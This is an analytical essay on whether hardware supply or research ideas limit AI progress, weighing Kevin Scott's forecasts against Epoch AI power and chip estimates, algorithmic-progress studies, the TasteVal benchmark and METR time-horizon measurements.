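DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and many people took its low cost as a sign that AI needed far less hardware than they had thought. The reaction surprised Scott. He told Stebbings that the work was technically solid, but that models had been getting cheaper to run for years and R1 continued that trend. He also said Microsoft already had more interesting models that it had chosen not to release. Outsiders can't check that claim, but his own earlier forecast supports the rest of what he said.

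In his memo, he recalled predicting at a White House meeting in 2023, soon after GPT-4's launch, that training an equally good model would become at least 10 times cheaper within 18 to 24 months. That means the cost would fall by a factor of three to five each year. He cited DeepSeek-V3, the model on which the company built R1, as evidence that this had mostly come true. Its reported training compute cost less than $6 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million, at least 17 times as much. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek counted only the final training run, not earlier experiments or salaries. Still, the saving is large enough that the forecast looks right.

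Cheaper training helps followers most. A company that only wants to match GPT-4 needs much less hardware than OpenAI did, while a company at the frontier can use the same savings to train something better on the hardware it has. Scott similarly wrote that if progress stopped, the value of training would fall to zero and companies would compete only on the cost of inference.

### How his predictions have fared

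In the same interview with Stebbings, Scott predicted that AI would generate 95% of new code within five years, or by the spring of 2030. TechSpot quoted his qualification that "authorship is still going to be human", meaning that people would work at a higher level of abstraction and keep the more interesting parts of the job. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. These companies adopt such tools earlier than almost anyone, so the forecast is on course there but still open for the industry as a whole.

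He also expected agents to have much better memories and to work in the background within a year. OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, and in May both OpenAI and GitHub introduced coding agents that work on a task while the user does something else. Microsoft owns GitHub, so he was partly describing his own company's plans. His prediction that agents would move from five-second tasks to five-minute ones was too modest. In his February memo he had already described how Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool, took five minutes to do a programming job that would have taken him a week in graduate school. In March the evaluator METR found that the best models could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

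Scott's boldest prediction, made to Thompson, was that a computer would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, before a mathematician did. He thought the proof would be extremely complex and would probably involve human help. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, put its length at 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Scott was right on each point, though he had set no deadline. The proof shows how far models have come since 2024, but not how much of that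 progress was due to scale.

Scott doesn't give a date for human-level AI in any of these interviews. He came closest in a conversation during a Build conference, reported in Every's *Microsoft’s CTO on How to Build Enduring Businesses in the AI Era*. He hoped that within two or three years a model could "synthesize a Kevin Scott" to serve as Microsoft's CTO, though he was talking about handing over the annoying parts of his job.

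Scott's forecasts have been least reliable about Microsoft's own capacity. In the February 2025 memo he wrote that the company was moving quickly from a giant deficit to a likely surplus, and might have significantly more power than it needed by 2027. The shortage lasted into 2026. Scott, like the finance department, had expected it to end. His memo was not an endorsement of the construction pause then under way, since he also wrote that in a boom it is better to have too much capacity than too little. In October 2025 he said that even Microsoft's most ambitious forecasts had been too low, a group that included his own.

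## What outside research says about compute and ideas as limits

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in August 2024, is the most detailed public forecast of supply for the whole industry. The compute used in the largest training runs was then growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly ten thousand times as many as GPT-4 took. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four possible limits would allow.

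| Limit | Supply available by 2030 | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the delay within each training step. The steps have to run in sequence, so beyond some point adding chips no longer shortens the run. Epoch expected power to limit training first and chips second, with data and latency becoming limits later. The estimated ranges overlap so much that this order is only a best guess, and the most pessimistic estimate for data gives a lower limit than the one for chips.

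Epoch estimated that a 2030 training run would need around 6 gigawatts of power, three times what Microsoft now devotes to all its AI chips. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which had used 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large, but Epoch expected better chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer runs to make it 24 times as power-efficient, so it would need about 200 times as much power. Epoch still judged such a run likely to be feasible. It put the cost of the power infrastructure at about 40% of the cost of the GPUs, and thought a company willing to pay could add natural gas or solar generation within three to five years.

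Later work has reached broadly similar conclusions. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW, according to a copy of the summary on the Longterm Wiki. Epoch's *AI in 2030* again found that growth could continue to the end of the decade. It listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with a loss of investor confidence and tight regulation.

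However, the industry's supply is growing more slowly than the fourfold rate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running collection of the group's findings, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A few companies can grow faster than that by taking a larger share of the supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Starting from 25% of a total that grows 2.5 times a year, they would need the entire supply in about three years if their own use grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute is doing. They would need it in about seven and a half years if their use grew threefold a year, like OpenAI's spending. They would run short sooner than that, since other buyers won't give up all their chips.

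So customers can face a severe shortage while the frontier companies' own compute keeps growing fast. Epoch also estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. This estimate, which comes from outside Microsoft, supports Scott's account of the shortage.

### How far better methods depend on scale

Scott gives software more credit than chips for making AI cheaper to run. If better methods alone could keep models improving, slower growth in hardware would matter less. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used data on hundreds of past models to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times a year. Their main model assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at any scale. They also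 tried versions in which methods could change how performance improves with scale, but left this effect out because their estimates of it were close to zero.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested, including the move to the transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at small scale, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding estimates from other papers for the improvements they couldn't test still left the total below 100.

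Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers increased the scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one piece after another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. The "Chinchilla" rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data added a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted added about 2.6. Together these multiply to a total gain of about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

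On these figures, the transformer became many times more valuable after its invention because companies trained larger models with it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including those from energy and chip supply, could slow algorithmic progress too. Such limits could also make good ideas harder to recognize, because a method that will matter at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test.

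This study is the best outside support for putting hardware first, but it extrapolates far beyond its experiments, which used models of at most 29 million parameters. GPT-3 had 6,000 times as many. The extrapolation is sensitive to small errors in the measured slopes, and its result is still a factor of 6.5 below Ho and colleagues' total. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, though it made inference much more expensive.

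The same result can also support the view that ideas limit progress more than compute does. If two changes account for nearly nine tenths of eleven years' progress, ideas that important are rare, and the industry could run short of them even with plenty of GPUs.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past methods favored large scale but offers another possible reason. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large clusters because they expected to have them. If hardware stopped growing, they might turn to methods that get more out of a fixed amount of compute. The paper also describes an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With an algorithm quality of 100 and 10 units of compute, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Because compute is the limit here, doubling algorithm quality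 changes nothing, while doubling compute raises capability to 400.

### Whether researchers can replace hardware

AI research uses compute as well as people, because researchers have to run experiments to test their ideas. A lab short of GPUs might hire more researchers to design fewer, better experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

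They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a lab raises its compute per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and at 0, extra researchers are useless without extra compute. Their first model gave 2.58, so people can replace compute fairly easily. Their second gave −0.10, which is impossible under their theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

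The models give different results because they define compute differently. In the first, compute means raw computation. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, and labs used far more of it per employee, as one would expect if they were replacing labor with compute. In the second, compute means the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest AI model. Frontier models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Labs kept paying for the experiments, which suggests that researchers needed them.

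The choice between the two models depends on whether small experiments are a reliable guide to large AI models. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that they sometimes aren't, which favors the second model. But the second model has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no year-by-year figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of possible frontier experiments constant in every lab and year, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their study clarifies the dispute but can't settle it.

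*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides more direct evidence by measuring how much experimentation good judgment saves. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. A person or an AI model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran every experiment on one H100 GPU, with up to 40 hours of GPU time per attempt. They recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

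Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with that GPU time as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It typically reached the lower of its own and the human's final scores in less than half the time the human took. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models on this measure has doubled about every three months.

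For a lab with a fixed number of GPUs, better judgment of this kind works like extra hardware, though only for research. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that training, experiments and inference each use roughly a third of AI power. If a lab made its experiments 2.3 times as efficient, it could free about 19% of its total compute while doing the same research. Or it could do 2.3 times as much research, if results from one H100 carry over to its own projects.

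These results may not carry over fully. The tasks had clear scores and quick feedback, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more. The quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months, a much slower improvement than in their efficiency. Among 540 final submissions from AI models, Jaffe and Sherburn found none with a truly new component. Nearly all the human submissions also reused or combined known methods, and none was classed as an invention, so the tasks may not have called for one. The benchmark shows that AI can get more out of a limited supply of GPUs, but it has little bearing on whether AI can invent something as significant as the transformer.

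### How long a shortage would delay progress

"Effective compute" is the amount of compute researchers would have needed to get the same results with the old methods. Its growth factor is the growth factor of physical compute multiplied by that of efficiency. The time to a thousandfold gain in effective compute is ln 1,000 divided by the natural logarithm of that product. The growth rates below are illustrative.

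| Physical compute, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 2.8 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 6 times | 3.9 |
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 6 times | 3.9 |
| 2 times | 2 times | 4 times | 5.0 |
| No growth | 2 times | 2 times | 10.0 |

If hardware growth slows from 4 to 2 times a year, the thousandfold gain comes about 13 months later. If efficiency growth then also slows to 2 times a year, because new methods depend on scale, the total delay is a little over two years. In this model, a supply limit delays progress, which would stop only if efficiency gains and hardware growth both ended, as in the extreme case from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

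It is plausible for hardware capacity to double each year. Microsoft's plan for 2032 implies that the power for its own AI chips will grow 36% a year, and Epoch found that GPU performance per watt had been improving by about 28% a year. Combined, these rates would multiply capacity by 1.7 each year, not counting rented capacity.

The table also shows why a hardware shortage alone doesn't prove that hardware matters more than ideas. Halving the growth factor for efficiency, from 3 to 1.5, causes the same delay as halving the growth factor for hardware. Ranking the two limits would require knowing which kind of growth is more likely to slow, and by how much.

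### Progress between supercomputers

METR measures models often enough to test Scott's claim that the public sees progress only every couple of years, when a new supercomputer is ready. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that relates the time people take on a task to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need, and the AI usually finishes the same tasks several times faster.

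A forum post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimated that time horizons in METR's data were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results. The update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At tenfold a year, horizons grow a hundredfold in two years. Users have seen this gain in small steps, whereas if Scott's description still held, they would see it all at once after two years. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR added results for five successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 alone.

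METR's time horizon trend looks solid, but how well it reflects real work is less clear. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Even if Naam is right that the extrapolated horizons are too long, models can still be improving every few months.

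Companies get these gains partly by training existing models further, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. They can do this repeatedly without waiting for a new data center. They can also use more compute at inference by letting the model reason for longer or make several attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent speedup was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Models' judgment has lagged behind these skills. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

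Hardware gains also arrive more steadily than they used to. Epoch finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Different companies set these records, so the public sees steady progress even though each company may still wait a year or two for its own next machine.

Scott could reply that all of these methods consume compute. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate enormous numbers of attempts, most of which the company throws away, and longer reasoning uses more compute for every answer. If this is right, the steady gains since 2024 show that companies have found new uses for GPUs, and he was wrong only about the timing. The forum post on METR's data went further, predicting that the growth of time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute use. A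 company that uses 1% of its compute on a method can increase that share tenfold, and then nearly tenfold again, without adding capacity. After that, the method can grow only as fast as the company's total compute. METR's November update still found exponential growth in some abilities, but the forecast period has another year to run.

The reply also applies to ideas, now that AI does some of the research. In one test, Jaffe and Sherburn had an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% for 53% more money, though the uncertainty range includes no gain. If a lab can buy better judgment this way, a shortage of GPUs also limits its ideas.

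The pace of progress at Anthropic should help show whether compute or ideas limit AI more, but the public evidence is thin. METR studied the company from inside in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing part of the research. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speedup. The industry's chip supply did not accelerate similarly, so hardware growth alone is an unlikely explanation. But Anthropic was also increasing its spending on compute fourfold a year, and AI systems doing research need GPUs to run on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,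 because it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much of the speedup came from better ideas and how much from extra hardware.
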